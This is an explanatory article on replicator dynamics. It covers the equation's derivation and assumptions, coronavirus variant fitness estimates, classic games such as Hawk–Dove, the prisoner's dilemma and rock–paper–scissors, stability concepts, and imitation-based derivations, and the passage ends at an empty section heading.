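# Replicator dynamics: a mathematical model of selection among competing variants, and its use for culture, technology and software

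## The replicator equation, where it comes from and what it assumes

The replicator equation is a mathematical model of selection among competing types in a population, such as strains of a virus, ways of fighting or words for the same thing. It gives the rate at which each type becomes more or less common. A type's share of the population grows if it multiplies faster than the population average and shrinks if it multiplies more slowly. Two mathematicians wrote the equation in 1978 to study contests between animals. Researchers have since applied it to first names, grammar, energy technologies, firms, computer programs and learning algorithms.

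In all these uses, a *variant* is one of the competing types, and its *share* is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, so the shares add up to one. Its *fitness* is the rate at which it multiplies, or at which people adopt it, per unit already present. For example, a virus strain with a fitness of 0.1 per day adds roughly a tenth to its numbers each day. *Mean fitness* is the population's average fitness, with each variant weighted by its share. High fitness does not imply that a variant benefits anyone.

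### Animal contests and earlier versions

The replicator equation grew out of the question of why rivals of the same species so often back down instead of fighting to the death. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price explained this by what benefits the individual animal, whereas biologists had previously said that total war would be bad for the species. They used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, to work out when an aggressive male does better than a peaceful one. The answer depends on how many other aggressive males he is likely to meet. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, retell the argument as showing that when fights are harmful enough, a population ends up with a few aggressive individuals among mostly peaceful ones.

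Maynard Smith and Price asked which mixtures of strategies could resist a small group of deviants, but their test didn't describe how a mixture changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) added that description in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Others had simulated or commented on what happens away from the stable mixture, but Taylor and Jonker knew of no systematic attempt to write down the dynamics.

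Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the replicator equation in 1983. "Replicator" was Richard Dawkins's word for anything that can give rise to an endless series of copies and that comes in variants whose properties affect how many copies there are. *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984) points to equations of the same kind in the population genetics of Fisher, Haldane and Wright, and in Manfred Eigen's 1971 work on self-copying molecules before the origin of life. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) still credits Taylor and Jonker with introducing the equation, which seems fair for models of behaviour.

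### From growing numbers to changing shares

The derivation takes a few lines. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals of variant i, and suppose that each variant grows exponentially at its own rate fᵢ, its fitness:

dnᵢ/dt = fᵢ nᵢ

Add up all the variants to get the total, N. The total grows at the average of the individual rates, which is the mean fitness m:

dN/dt = m N, where m = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … and xᵢ = nᵢ/N is the share of variant i

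A share is a ratio, and the growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom. The top grows at rate fᵢ and the bottom at rate m, so the share grows at rate fᵢ − m:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − m)

This is the replicator equation. Suppose three variants, A, B and C, have fitnesses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 and shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Mean fitness is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.11.

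| Variant | Share | Fitness | Fitness minus mean | Rate of change of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.11 | −0.066 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.09 | +0.027 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.5 | +0.39 | +0.039 |

The three rates of change add up to zero, as they must. A's numbers nearly triple in each unit of time, but its share falls only because the others grow faster.

B's share is rising now because its fitness is above the mean of 1.11. But C is spreading too, which raises the mean. If the fitnesses stay constant, the mean passes B's fitness of 1.2 after about 2.8 units of time. B's share peaks then, at about 34%, and falls afterwards. So a rising share is poor evidence that a variant will win in the end. With constant fitnesses, the fittest variant always takes over. Sigmund regarded this case as almost trivial mathematically, but it was a serious problem for Eigen's molecules, because the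 information in a sequence is lost when the sequence dies out.

The derivation does not require fitnesses to stay constant. They may change with the season, or with the shares themselves. The second case is called *frequency dependence*, and the classic example is Ronald Fisher's 1930 argument about the sex ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the rarer sex has more grandchildren on average, so selection pushes the ratio towards equal numbers. Animal contests are also frequency-dependent, because the payoff to aggression depends on how common aggression is. Whether the shares settle down or cycle depends on the details of the contest.

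### Mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance

With constant fitnesses, the equation also gives the speed at which the population as a whole improves. Mean fitness changes only because shares change, so its rate of change is the sum of each fitness times the rate of change of its share. For A, B and C this is

1.0 × (−0.066) + 1.2 × 0.027 + 1.5 × 0.039 = 0.0249

Now take the variance in fitness, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

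0.6 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.09² + 0.1 × 0.39² = 0.0249

The two numbers always agree. Substituting the replicator equation into the first sum gives the sum of xᵢ fᵢ (fᵢ − m). Since the terms xᵢ (fᵢ − m) add up to zero, replacing the fᵢ in front with fᵢ − m doesn't change the total. The result is the sum of xᵢ (fᵢ − m)², which is the variance.

Selection therefore works on differences. When all variants are equally fit the mean stands still, and when one variant has nearly taken over there is little left to gain. In the example C supplies about 60% of the variance with 10% of the population. The result fails under frequency dependence: where cheats do better than cooperators in every encounter, cheats spread, and the average payoff can fall as they do. (The Price equation, a more general piece of accounting, covers changes of that kind and also copying that alters what it copies.)

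### Separate generations

Some populations change in steps, with one generation replacing the last. Let fᵢ now be the number of additional individuals that each individual gives rise to per generation, so that −1 means it dies without offspring. Each variant's numbers then grow by a factor of 1 + fᵢ and the total grows by a factor of 1 + m. The new share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ (1 + fᵢ) / (1 + m)

and the change in share is xᵢ (fᵢ − m) / (1 + m). This is the continuous expression divided by 1 + m. With the numbers above, the changes are −0.031, +0.013 and +0.018, and the next generation has shares of 0.569, 0.313 and 0.118. Many authors, the Stanford Encyclopedia's among them, fold the 1 into the definition and let "fitness" mean the whole multiplication factor. The new share is then the old share times fitness over mean fitness.

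The discrete and continuous versions agree closely when the time steps are short, but may differ when the steps are long, because a discrete jump can overshoot an equilibrium that continuous change would reach. Taylor and Jonker gave an example of this with three strategies.

### Two variants: the S-shaped curve and the straight line

With only two variants, one share is enough to describe the population. Call it x, and let s be the variant's *fitness advantage*, the difference between its fitness and its rival's. The variant's fitness then exceeds the mean by (1 − x)s, and the equation becomes

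dx/dt = s x (1 − x)

The product x(1 − x) is close to zero when the variant is rare or nearly universal, and it is largest when x is one half. If s is constant, the share therefore follows an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

The same S-shaped curve becomes a straight line if we plot the variant's *log-odds*, the logarithm of its share divided by the rest, ln(x/(1 − x)). Since the total cancels, the log-odds also equals ln(n₁/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the two variants' numbers. These numbers grow at rates f₁ and f₂, so the line has a constant slope of f₁ − f₂ = s, the fitness advantage.

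A variant with an advantage of 0.1 per day and a starting share of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. To reach a 50% share, or odds of 1 to 1, the log of its odds must rise by ln 99, about 4.6, which takes about 46 days at 0.1 per day. The variant needs 24 of those days to reach 10%. Its share grows by about a tenth of a percentage point a day at 1% and by two and a half points a day at 50%, although its advantage stays the same. Someone watching only the share could wrongly conclude that something had happened to speed up its growth.

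A straight line in log-odds is a more demanding test of data than an S-shaped curve. Many kinds of processes produce S-shaped curves, including many without competition, but a constant advantage must produce a straight line in log-odds. A bend means that the advantage changed or that something besides selection was involved. The test works only if the straight stretches were not picked out beforehand. *A data‐driven sliding‐window pairwise comparative approach for the estimation of transmission fitness* uses this slope to measure coronavirus variants, and its method includes choosing time windows in which the line fits well. That is sensible for estimating a slope, but it cannot show that the slope is constant.

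With more than two variants and constant fitnesses, each share is

xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(0) exp(fᵢt) / [x₁(0) exp(f₁t) + x₂(0) exp(f₂t) + …]

Fitting this formula to counts is called multinomial logistic regression. Adding the same amount to every variant's fitness doesn't change the shares, so we can estimate only differences in fitness from a record of shares, not the absolute values.

### A measured case: the Alpha variant of the coronavirus

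In autumn 2020, a new variant of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, began to spread in southeast England. The variant, B.1.1.7, later became known as Alpha. Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, measured its advantage using a British collection of more than 150,000 virus genomes, each from a sample with a known date and place. They counted the samples from each lineage over time and fitted a version of the formula above whose slopes could change over time.

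Alpha's growth rate was 0.104 per day higher than that of B.1.177, the previously dominant lineage (95% confidence interval 0.100 to 0.108). A variant with that advantage grows from 1% to 50% of infections in about 44 days. Davies and colleagues also calculated that, if 5.5 days pass between one infection and the next, each person with Alpha infected about 77% more people than a person with B.1.177 did, since exp(0.104 × 5.5) = 1.77. By 29 March 2021, Alpha accounted for about 95% of new infections in England.

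The narrow interval around 0.104 covers only sampling error within one model, and other analyses gave different estimates. Ordinary test results could stand in for sequencing because a common commercial test missed one gene of Alpha, and these results gave 0.109. Sequences or tests from Denmark, Switzerland and the United States gave 0.080, 0.101 and 0.084. A regression of local reproduction numbers (the average number of people whom one case infects) on the local share of Alpha gave only 0.067, which would lengthen the 44 days to 69. Some spread is expected because these comparisons do not all include the same rivals, but "somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11" still reflects the uncertainty better than the interval does.

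A variant can also become more common without any advantage if it happens to be common in places where the epidemic is growing fast for other reasons. Davies and colleagues used phone mobility data and contact surveys to check for this, and found no substantial difference in social mixing between areas with a lot of Alpha and areas with little.

An estimate can change a great deal early on, before several months of data are available. *Inferring effects of mutations on SARS-CoV-2 transmission from genomic surveillance data* reconstructs what the data would have shown at each date. In that reconstruction, the estimated advantage from Alpha's new mutations was around 15% when British health officials first flagged the variant and around 45% when they declared it a variant of concern.

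#### How well the estimates forecast shares

Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, made retrospective forecasts for eight countries at twice-monthly dates in 2022, using only the sequences available on each date. They compared 30-day forecasts that assumed constant variant advantages with the shares observed in later data. For the United States, the median error was 0.7 percentage points and the mean error was 6.3. Assuming that the latest observed shares would not change gave a median error of 2.0 points and a mean error of 13.1. In Vietnam and in Trinidad and Tobago, where sequences were scarce, the mean error of the constant-advantage forecasts was close to 12 points.

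The median and mean differ because most forecasts were very good and a few were badly wrong. The median probably makes the method look better than it is, since on most dates most variants are either nearly absent or nearly universal, and their shares hardly change. Estimated advantages also changed sharply in a variant's first one to three weeks, when a health authority would most like to know them.

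In a later real-time test, *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) collected weekly estimates from several teams between October 2024 and June 2025, reaching up to ten days ahead. Their simple baseline model assumed constant advantages and used one set of curves for the whole country. Outside California, no team beat it on the main score for point estimates, and one roughly tied with it. This is limited support for assuming constant advantages, because some states had very little data. Idaho, Maine and Nebraska each contributed a single sequence in the whole period, and MacArthur and colleagues suspect that more complex models had too little data to benefit from their complexity. They add that the baseline has done worse since. Here too, forecasts were poorer early in a new variant's rise.

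Constant advantages also imply that one variant must eventually dominate, but the virus does not always follow this pattern. Bakis, Magee and Olesen (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of variant forecasting models*, point to the months after mid-2023, when the leading variant's share fell below half and no other passed that mark until early 2024. Immunity is one likely reason advantages do not last, since a variant's success depends on how many people can still catch it. *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape* models all circulating variants as having nearly the same built-in ability to spread and attributes the differences in their growth to the population's history of infection. The replicator equation can accommodate changing advantages, but a forecaster then has to predict the fitnesses as well as the shares.

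### What the equation assumes

The equation assumes **a large population**, because it leaves out the luck involved in real copying. *Drift* is the change in shares caused by this luck rather than by differences in fitness. Suppose each member of a new generation copies a random member of the old one, and a variant starts at 50%. Its share typically moves by about five percentage points in one generation in a population of 100, and by a twentieth of a point in a population of a million. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) derives the replicator equation from the Moran process, a standard model in which individuals reproduce and die one at a time in a population of fixed size. The result holds for short times as the population grows without limit. For the coronavirus, the assumption looks safe at national scale. Abousamra and colleagues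 found similar errors for Denmark and for the United Kingdom, which has about eleven times as many people, once they matched the number of sequences. The assumption is never safe for a variant with only a handful of copies, which can vanish whatever its fitness.

The replicator equation assumes a **well-mixed population**, in which everyone is equally likely to meet, or to copy, anyone else. The spread of the Alpha variant did not fit this assumption. Alpha took off first around London and Kent, and *Spatiotemporal invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 emergence* reports that its growth across the country was correlated with people's movements. If every town follows the same S-shaped curve but starts on a different date, the national curve is flatter than the local ones, so estimating the variant's advantage from the national log-odds gives too low a figure. Fitting regions separately,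 as Davies and colleagues did, reduces this error.

**Faithful copying.** Taylor and Jonker assumed that each individual has one parent, inherits that parent's strategy and keeps it for life. *Mutation*, which is copying that turns one variant into another, breaks this assumption. In human affairs it includes deliberate invention, and the replicator–mutator equation adds a term for it. Sexual reproduction also breaks the assumption when the variants are combinations of genes, because it shuffles the genes of two parents. The copying need not be biological. Taylor and Jonker allowed that individuals might switch to strategies that are doing well, and some rules of imitation lead to the same equation.

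**The equation assumes that no new variants appear.** A share's rate of change is always a multiple of the share itself, so a share of zero stays at zero. In practice, this is probably the tightest limit on forecasting. Even the best possible replicator model of the British Covid epidemic in January 2021 would have shown Alpha near 100% by the summer, but by then Delta was replacing it.

The equation treats all members of a variant as alike, but people have to decide where one variant ends and the next begins. In October 2024 the group that maintains one of the two main naming systems for the virus recognised two new variants, whose members had previously been counted as parts of older ones. When a variant is a mixture like this, the variance result applies within it. Its fitter members take over, so its average fitness gradually rises even though no individual lineage has changed.

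The replicator equation tracks shares rather than totals, so a variant can gain share while its numbers fall. If one strain shrinks by 2% a day and its rival by 12%, the first has an advantage of roughly 0.1 per day and will become dominant even as the epidemic dies out. Bakis and colleagues consider this a drawback of forecasting shares alone, because hospitals need to know how many infections to expect.

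The replicator equation can leave out total population size only if that size does not affect which type is gaining. Tarnita and Traulsen analyse a case where it does. Two types have different built-in growth rates, they help or hinder each other when they meet, and the population cannot grow beyond some limit. Encounters are rare while the population is small, so the built-in growth rates decide which type gains, but encounters matter more as the population grows. The equation for the shares therefore contains the population size, and solving it requires a second equation for that size. Tarnita and Traulsen conclude that no replicator equation exists in this case. One could also say that the equation still holds at every instant, with fitnesses that depend on population size, but no longer predicts anything by itself.

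## Contests between strategies: when shares settle and when they cycle

In the animal contests for which Taylor and Jonker wrote the replicator equation, the variants are strategies, such as fighting or backing down. A *payoff matrix* lists what each strategy earns against each other strategy. Its entry aᵢⱼ is the payoff, measured in offspring, to an individual that uses strategy i against an opponent that uses strategy j. In a well-mixed population the chance of meeting a user of strategy j is xⱼ, so the fitness of strategy i is its expected payoff:

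fᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + …

This makes fitness frequency-dependent, and the numbers in the matrix decide whether the shares come to rest.

### Hawk–Dove: a stable mixture

In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury counts as −4. A dove threatens but retreats if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages to −1. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves get 1 each on average.

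| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If x is the share of hawks, a hawk's fitness is −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x and a dove's is 1 − x. The hawks' fitness advantage is therefore 1 − 2x, and the equation for two variants becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

Hawks gain share while they make up less than half the population and lose it when they make up more, so any mixture of hawks and doves settles at half hawks. A population with 1% hawks has 40% after about 6.4 units of time and 49% after about 11. On a log-odds plot, the line starts with a slope of almost 1 and flattens as the hawks spread, because their advantage shrinks. More generally, the hawk share settles at the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury. If the prize is worth more than that loss, hawks take over completely.

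This is the simplest version of the "limited war" that Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, explained by its benefit to individuals. The animals are still worse off in the mixture than they would be among doves alone. A general formula in *Modelling the dynamics of traits involved in fighting-predators–prey system* gives a mean fitness of 1 − 2x², which falls from 1 to one half as hawks spread from almost none to half of the population.

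### Coordination: the starting shares decide

Now suppose that two individuals benefit only if they do the same thing. If both use A they get 2 each, if both use B they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. With x as the share of A, the fitness of A is 2x and the fitness of B is 1 − x, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 1)

The sign changes at one third, as it did at one half in Hawk–Dove, but in the opposite direction. Above one third A grows until everyone uses it, and below one third it disappears. A population that starts with 34% A ends up with nothing else, and one that starts with 33% ends up with only B, although everyone would be twice as well off with A. (The same arithmetic lies behind the idea that a technology can become locked in.)

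Hofbauer and Sigmund list only three possible outcomes for two strategies whose payoffs come from a matrix, apart from the trivial case in which both always earn the same. The two strategies can coexist, as in Hawk–Dove, the starting shares can determine which one wins, or one strategy can win from every starting point.

### The prisoner's dilemma: selection that lowers mean fitness

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game in which one strategy always wins. Each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* plots the replicator paths of two players with these payoffs, and every path ends in mutual defection.

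In a single population where y is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's fitness is 3y and a defector's is 5y + (1 − y) = 1 + 4y. Defectors have an advantage of 1 + y, which is positive whatever the shares, so their share grows. Mean fitness is 1 + 3y − y², which falls steadily from 3 to 1 as cooperators disappear.

The variance in fitness still pushes the mean upwards, as it does when fitnesses are constant, but a second term joins it because the fitnesses themselves now change:

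dm/dt = variance in fitness + average rate of change of the individual fitnesses

When half the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3. The variance in fitness is about 0.56, so replacing cooperators with defectors would by itself raise mean fitness by 0.56 per unit of time. But both types do better when cooperators are more common, and the share of cooperators is falling by 0.375 per unit of time. This lowers the fitness of the two types by an average of 1.31 per unit of time, so mean fitness falls by 0.75 overall.

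Hofbauer and Sigmund show that mean fitness never falls if the two players in every encounter receive equal payoffs, as they do in the coordination game above. Even then, mean fitness may not reach its maximum, depending on where the population starts. In the coordination game, a population that starts at 33% A reaches a mean fitness of 1, although 2 was possible.

A record of shares cannot show whether a population is growing better or worse off. Adding the same number to every payoff in one column of the payoff matrix changes what everyone earns against one kind of opponent. Since everyone meets that opponent equally often, all fitnesses change by the same amount and the shares move exactly as before. For example, if we subtract 5 from every payoff earned against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, defectors still take over along the same path, but mean fitness rises from −2 to 1 instead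 of falling.

### Rock–paper–scissors: shares that circle

With three strategies the shares need not settle at all. Let a win in rock–paper–scissors pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its fitness is s − p. Mean fitness is always zero, because every win is someone else's loss. The equations are

dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

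When rock is common, paper spreads, which lets scissors spread, which brings rock back. In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980), Zeeman showed that these swings do not die out, because the product of the shares of rock, paper and scissors (r, p and s) stays constant. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, here (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r), which is zero. The states with a given product form a closed loop around the point where each share is one third, so the shares keep moving around that loop.

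The population goes round this loop forever. If it starts with half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, every share swings between 19% and 50%. Starting nearer to equal shares gives smaller swings, and a small loop takes about 11 units of time. Each strategy's share averages one third over a complete loop of any size, so someone who pooled observations from many loops could easily mistake the cycle for a population with constant shares.

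The shares follow closed loops only when a win gains exactly as much as a loss takes away. *Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics* treats the game in which a win scores g and a loss scores −1. If g is greater than 1, the shares spiral in to one third each. If g is less than 1, they spiral outwards, and the population becomes almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors, with each phase lasting longer than the one before. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that in this case even the long-run averages of the shares do not converge. In a finite population, one of the strategies would soon die out during a phase when it was rare.

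Hofbauer and Sigmund mention bacteria that poison their neighbours and male lizards that sneak matings as natural examples of the game.

### Nash equilibria and rest points

Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by switching strategy if everyone else kept theirs. For a population, this means that all strategies in use earn the same and no unused strategy would earn more. A rest point of the replicator equation requires only that the strategies in use earn the same, because under the equation a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero.

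Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a rest point, but some rest points are not Nash equilibria. A population of only doves does not change under the equation, yet a single hawk in it would earn 2 where the doves earn 1, so hawks would spread. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general result, which the field calls its "folk theorem". A stable rest point must be a Nash equilibrium, and so must any mixture that the shares approach when all strategies are present at the start.

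The guarantee in the other direction is much weaker. A Nash equilibrium attracts nearby populations if it is *strict*, meaning that any deviation from it would lower the deviant's payoff, but otherwise it may not. In the coordination game, the mixture with one third A is a Nash equilibrium, but the shares move away from it on both sides. In rock–paper–scissors with g below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is equal shares, and no population that starts anywhere else ever reaches it.

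Like the replicator equation, other models of how players adapt can fail to reach equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that every adjustment process fails to reach it in some games if the process always moves the population towards better replies to its current state and responds smoothly to changes in the payoffs. This seems a good reason not to treat equilibrium as the default prediction when a game has three or more strategies.

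### Evolutionarily stable states and relative entropy

Maynard Smith and Price proposed a stricter test than Nash's. A mixture p is an *evolutionarily stable state* if any small group that joins the population with a different mixture q has a lower average fitness than the rest. In games with a payoff matrix, this means that newcomers must earn no more against residents than residents earn against each other. If they earn exactly as much, they must earn less against other newcomers than residents earn against newcomers. Day and Taylor (2003), in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games*, use the term stable "state" when each individual sticks to one strategy and stable "strategy" when individuals choose at random with fixed probabilities, but the mathematical condition is the same for both.

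The half-and-half mixture in Hawk–Dove passes the test. Hawks and doves earn the same against this mixture, so newcomers with any share y of hawks do as well against residents as the residents do. Against other newcomers, they do worse than residents would, by 2(y − ½)². The one-third mixture in the coordination game fails, because newcomers who lean towards either convention do better against each other than residents do against them. Equal shares in the balanced version of rock–paper–scissors also fail, but only narrowly, because newcomers and residents always earn the same.

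Taylor and Jonker's main theorem is that, under the continuous-time replicator equation, the shares return to any *regular* evolutionarily stable state after a small disturbance. Regularity rules out borderline cases by requiring that every unused strategy do strictly worse than those in use, and that deviants who only remix the strategies in use have a disadvantage proportional to the size of their group. Taylor and Jonker note that almost every game meets these requirements, and Zeeman later proved that an evolutionarily stable state attracts nearby populations even without them.

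The theorem has a short explanation in terms of *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another. The relative entropy between a target mixture p and the current shares x is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/x₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/x₂) + …

It is zero when the two mixtures are the same and positive otherwise. Only the logarithms of the current shares change with time, each at the rate fᵢ − m. The derivative is therefore

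dD/dt = m − (p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …)

The term in brackets is what a group with the target mixture would earn on average in the current population. So relative entropy falls whenever such a group would do better than the current population, and evolutionary stability requires exactly this near p. In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, Harper (2009) states the theorem that a mixture containing all the strategies is evolutionarily stable if and only if relative entropy to it falls from every nearby state.

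In Hawk–Dove, relative entropy to the half-and-half mixture falls at the rate ½(1 − 2x)² until the shares are equal. In balanced rock–paper–scissors, relative entropy to the equal three-way mixture stays constant, which is equivalent to Zeeman's constant product. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, interpret relative entropy as the information that the population has "left to learn". The analogy is apt if learning doesn't have to mean improvement. As hawks spread from 1% to one half, relative entropy falls towards zero, but mean fitness also falls by half.

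In games with a payoff matrix, stability can extend beyond small disturbances. If an evolutionarily stable state contains every strategy, any population that starts with every strategy present ends up there, whatever its starting shares.

### Stable without being evolutionarily stable

The converse of Taylor and Jonker's theorem is false, as they showed with this payoff matrix:

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
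|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Strategy 2 | 5 | a | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

For any a between −8 and 8.5, one rest point includes all three strategies. It is evolutionarily stable only if a is below 0, but the shares return to it after a small disturbance if a is below 3.

When a = 1, the shares at the rest point are 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35. If a small group of size ε joins with shares of 18/35, 17/35 and 0, the average payoff falls by 0.22ε for the residents and by 0.19ε for the newcomers. The newcomers do better than the residents, so the mixture is not evolutionarily stable.

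But the newcomers cannot make use of their advantage because they use different strategies. Those who use strategy 2 do better than the resident average, and those who use strategy 1 do worse. The population therefore shifts towards strategy 2 instead of towards the newcomers' mixture. That shift then favours strategy 3, and so on around the rest point. The shares spiral inwards, ending each circuit closer to the rest point, although their relative entropy to it rises for part of the way.

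The newcomers could profit as a group only if users of strategy 2 in effect gave up offspring to users of strategy 1, keeping the proportions at 18 to 17. Taylor and Jonker therefore saw evolutionary stability as protection against coordinated deviants as well as independent ones. They thought stability under the equation was the right criterion where fitness cannot be transferred, but they expected biologists to keep using evolutionary stability because it is easier to check and does not depend on one particular law of growth. The two criteria agree when there are only two strategies.

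A rest point that is stable but not evolutionarily stable may also attract the population from only some starting shares. Zeeman gives an example with payoff rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0). Equal shares of the three strategies are stable, and so is a population that uses only strategy 1. The outcome depends on the starting shares, as in the coordination game, even though one of the two outcomes is a mixture of all three strategies.

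#### A corrected mistake about limit cycles

Zeeman showed that, apart from the rest point, every path with all three strategies present is a closed loop when a = 3, and spirals outwards without approaching any loop when a is between 3 and 4. Taylor and Jonker were therefore right that the rest point becomes unstable when a is slightly above 3, but wrong that a *limit cycle*, a loop that nearby paths approach, surrounds it.

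The column rule from the prisoner's dilemma shows why. Subtracting 2, a and 3 from the three columns turns the rows into (0, 1 − a, 2), (3, 0, −3) and (−1, 4 − a, 0). For a between 1 and 4, this is rock–paper–scissors with unequal stakes, in which strategy 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3. The shares spiral inwards if the determinant of the new matrix, 9(3 − a), is positive, spiral outwards if it is negative, and follow closed loops if it is zero.

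Hofbauer and Sigmund report that limit cycles are impossible in any three-strategy game with a payoff matrix. They do occur with four strategies. Zeeman describes a model of four chemicals in which a small change in the rates turns a steady mixture into a regular oscillation, a "little chemical clock". Four strategies are also enough for chaos. *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium* presents numerical evidence of a strange attractor, a region within which the shares keep changing irregularly and never repeat.

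### Separate generations can overshoot

Taylor and Jonker illustrate overshooting with a game of rock–paper–scissors that has a small penalty ε for a tie. Equal shares of the three strategies are then evolutionarily stable. The population spirals in towards equal shares in continuous time, but spirals away from them when generations are separate.

In the discrete version, the shares move each generation in a straight step along the current direction of the continuous path. If the path is nearly a circle, that step ends outside the circle. With these payoffs, the inward pull from ε is never strong enough to offset this outward movement. For ε = 0.1, a small deviation from equal shares shrinks by about 3% per unit of time in the continuous equation but grows by about 13% per generation in the discrete one.

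The overshoot depends on how large the payoffs are compared with the number of offspring individuals would have without the game. In Taylor and Jonker's version, an individual with a payoff of zero leaves one successor. If it left more than about five and the payoffs stayed the same, the spiral would turn inwards again. Weak selection, which changes the shares only slightly in each generation, therefore brings the discrete model close to the continuous one.

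Overshooting can keep shares from settling even in a game with two strategies. Bhattacharjee, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Periodic orbits in deterministic discrete-time evolutionary game dynamics*, study a discrete version in which the change in share is xᵢ(fᵢ − m), without the division by 1 + m. Suppose we make the stakes in Hawk–Dove five times larger, with a prize of 10 and an injury cost of 20. Half hawks is still the evolutionarily stable state, but a population with slightly too few hawks now overshoots it and ends up alternating between about 28% and 72% hawks. For some other payoffs, the two-strategy version becomes chaotic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that this equation also appears in models of imitation, of cultural transmission between generations and of reinforcement learning. In these models, a "generation" may be just one round of adjustment, and the steps can be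 large.

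## People playing games in the laboratory

In a laboratory game, the shares of the strategies change only because players switch, not because players reproduce or die. The derivation from growing numbers therefore does not apply. The replicator equation can still hold, but only if players switch in a particular way.

### From imitation to the replicator equation

Suppose each player occasionally looks at one other player at random. The first player copies the other's strategy only if the other did better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Let k be the constant of proportionality and fᵢ the payoff to strategy i.

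Users of strategy j look at users of strategy i at a rate of xᵢxⱼ. If i pays more, players move from j to i at the rate k xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). If j pays more, they move the other way, and the same expression, now negative, gives the loss to i. Adding up over all the rival strategies gives

dxᵢ/dt = k xᵢ [x₁(fᵢ − f₁) + x₂(fᵢ − f₂) + …] = k xᵢ (fᵢ − m)

This is the replicator equation, with k setting the speed. For the variants in the first worked example, with k = 1, C gains 0.030 from A and 0.009 from B. The total, 0.039, equals C's gain when the variants reproduced.

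Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, found that proportional imitation is the best rule for a person who sees one other person's result in each round and wants a rule that raises expected payoffs in any game. A large population that uses it approximately follows the replicator equation in the short run. Björnerstedt and Weibull (1996), in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, also derived the equation from imitation. Ania, in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, summarises their result as showing that the equation describes a very large population of players who mimic better performers observed at random.

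Proportionality matters because payoffs often depend on luck. Suppose a safe strategy always pays 3, while a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. If players copy anyone who did better, they move on balance to the safe strategy, since it does better six times in ten. If they instead copy in proportion to how much better the other player did, the pull towards the risky strategy is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and the pull back is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The net pull towards the risky strategy is 1, which equals the difference between the average payoffs.

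Many models of imitation use the Fermi rule instead, in which the probability of copying rises along an S-shaped curve as the payoff difference grows. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that this rule does not lead to the replicator equation, even in an infinite population, because the probability is not linear in the payoff difference. With two strategies, the share still moves in the same direction and has the same rest points, and a constant payoff advantage still gives a straight line in log-odds, though with a different slope. With three or more strategies, the population can also follow a different path.

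The derivation also requires a large population in which few players revise their strategies at once. The textbook chapter *Agent-based models vs ODE models* gives this condition for all equations of this kind. Many laboratory games don't meet this condition because everyone chooses simultaneously in rounds. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three models with separate rounds, including proportional imitation. All three approach the replicator equation as the steps shrink, but with larger steps they can behave very differently from one another, even in simple two-strategy games.

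### Other ways of switching

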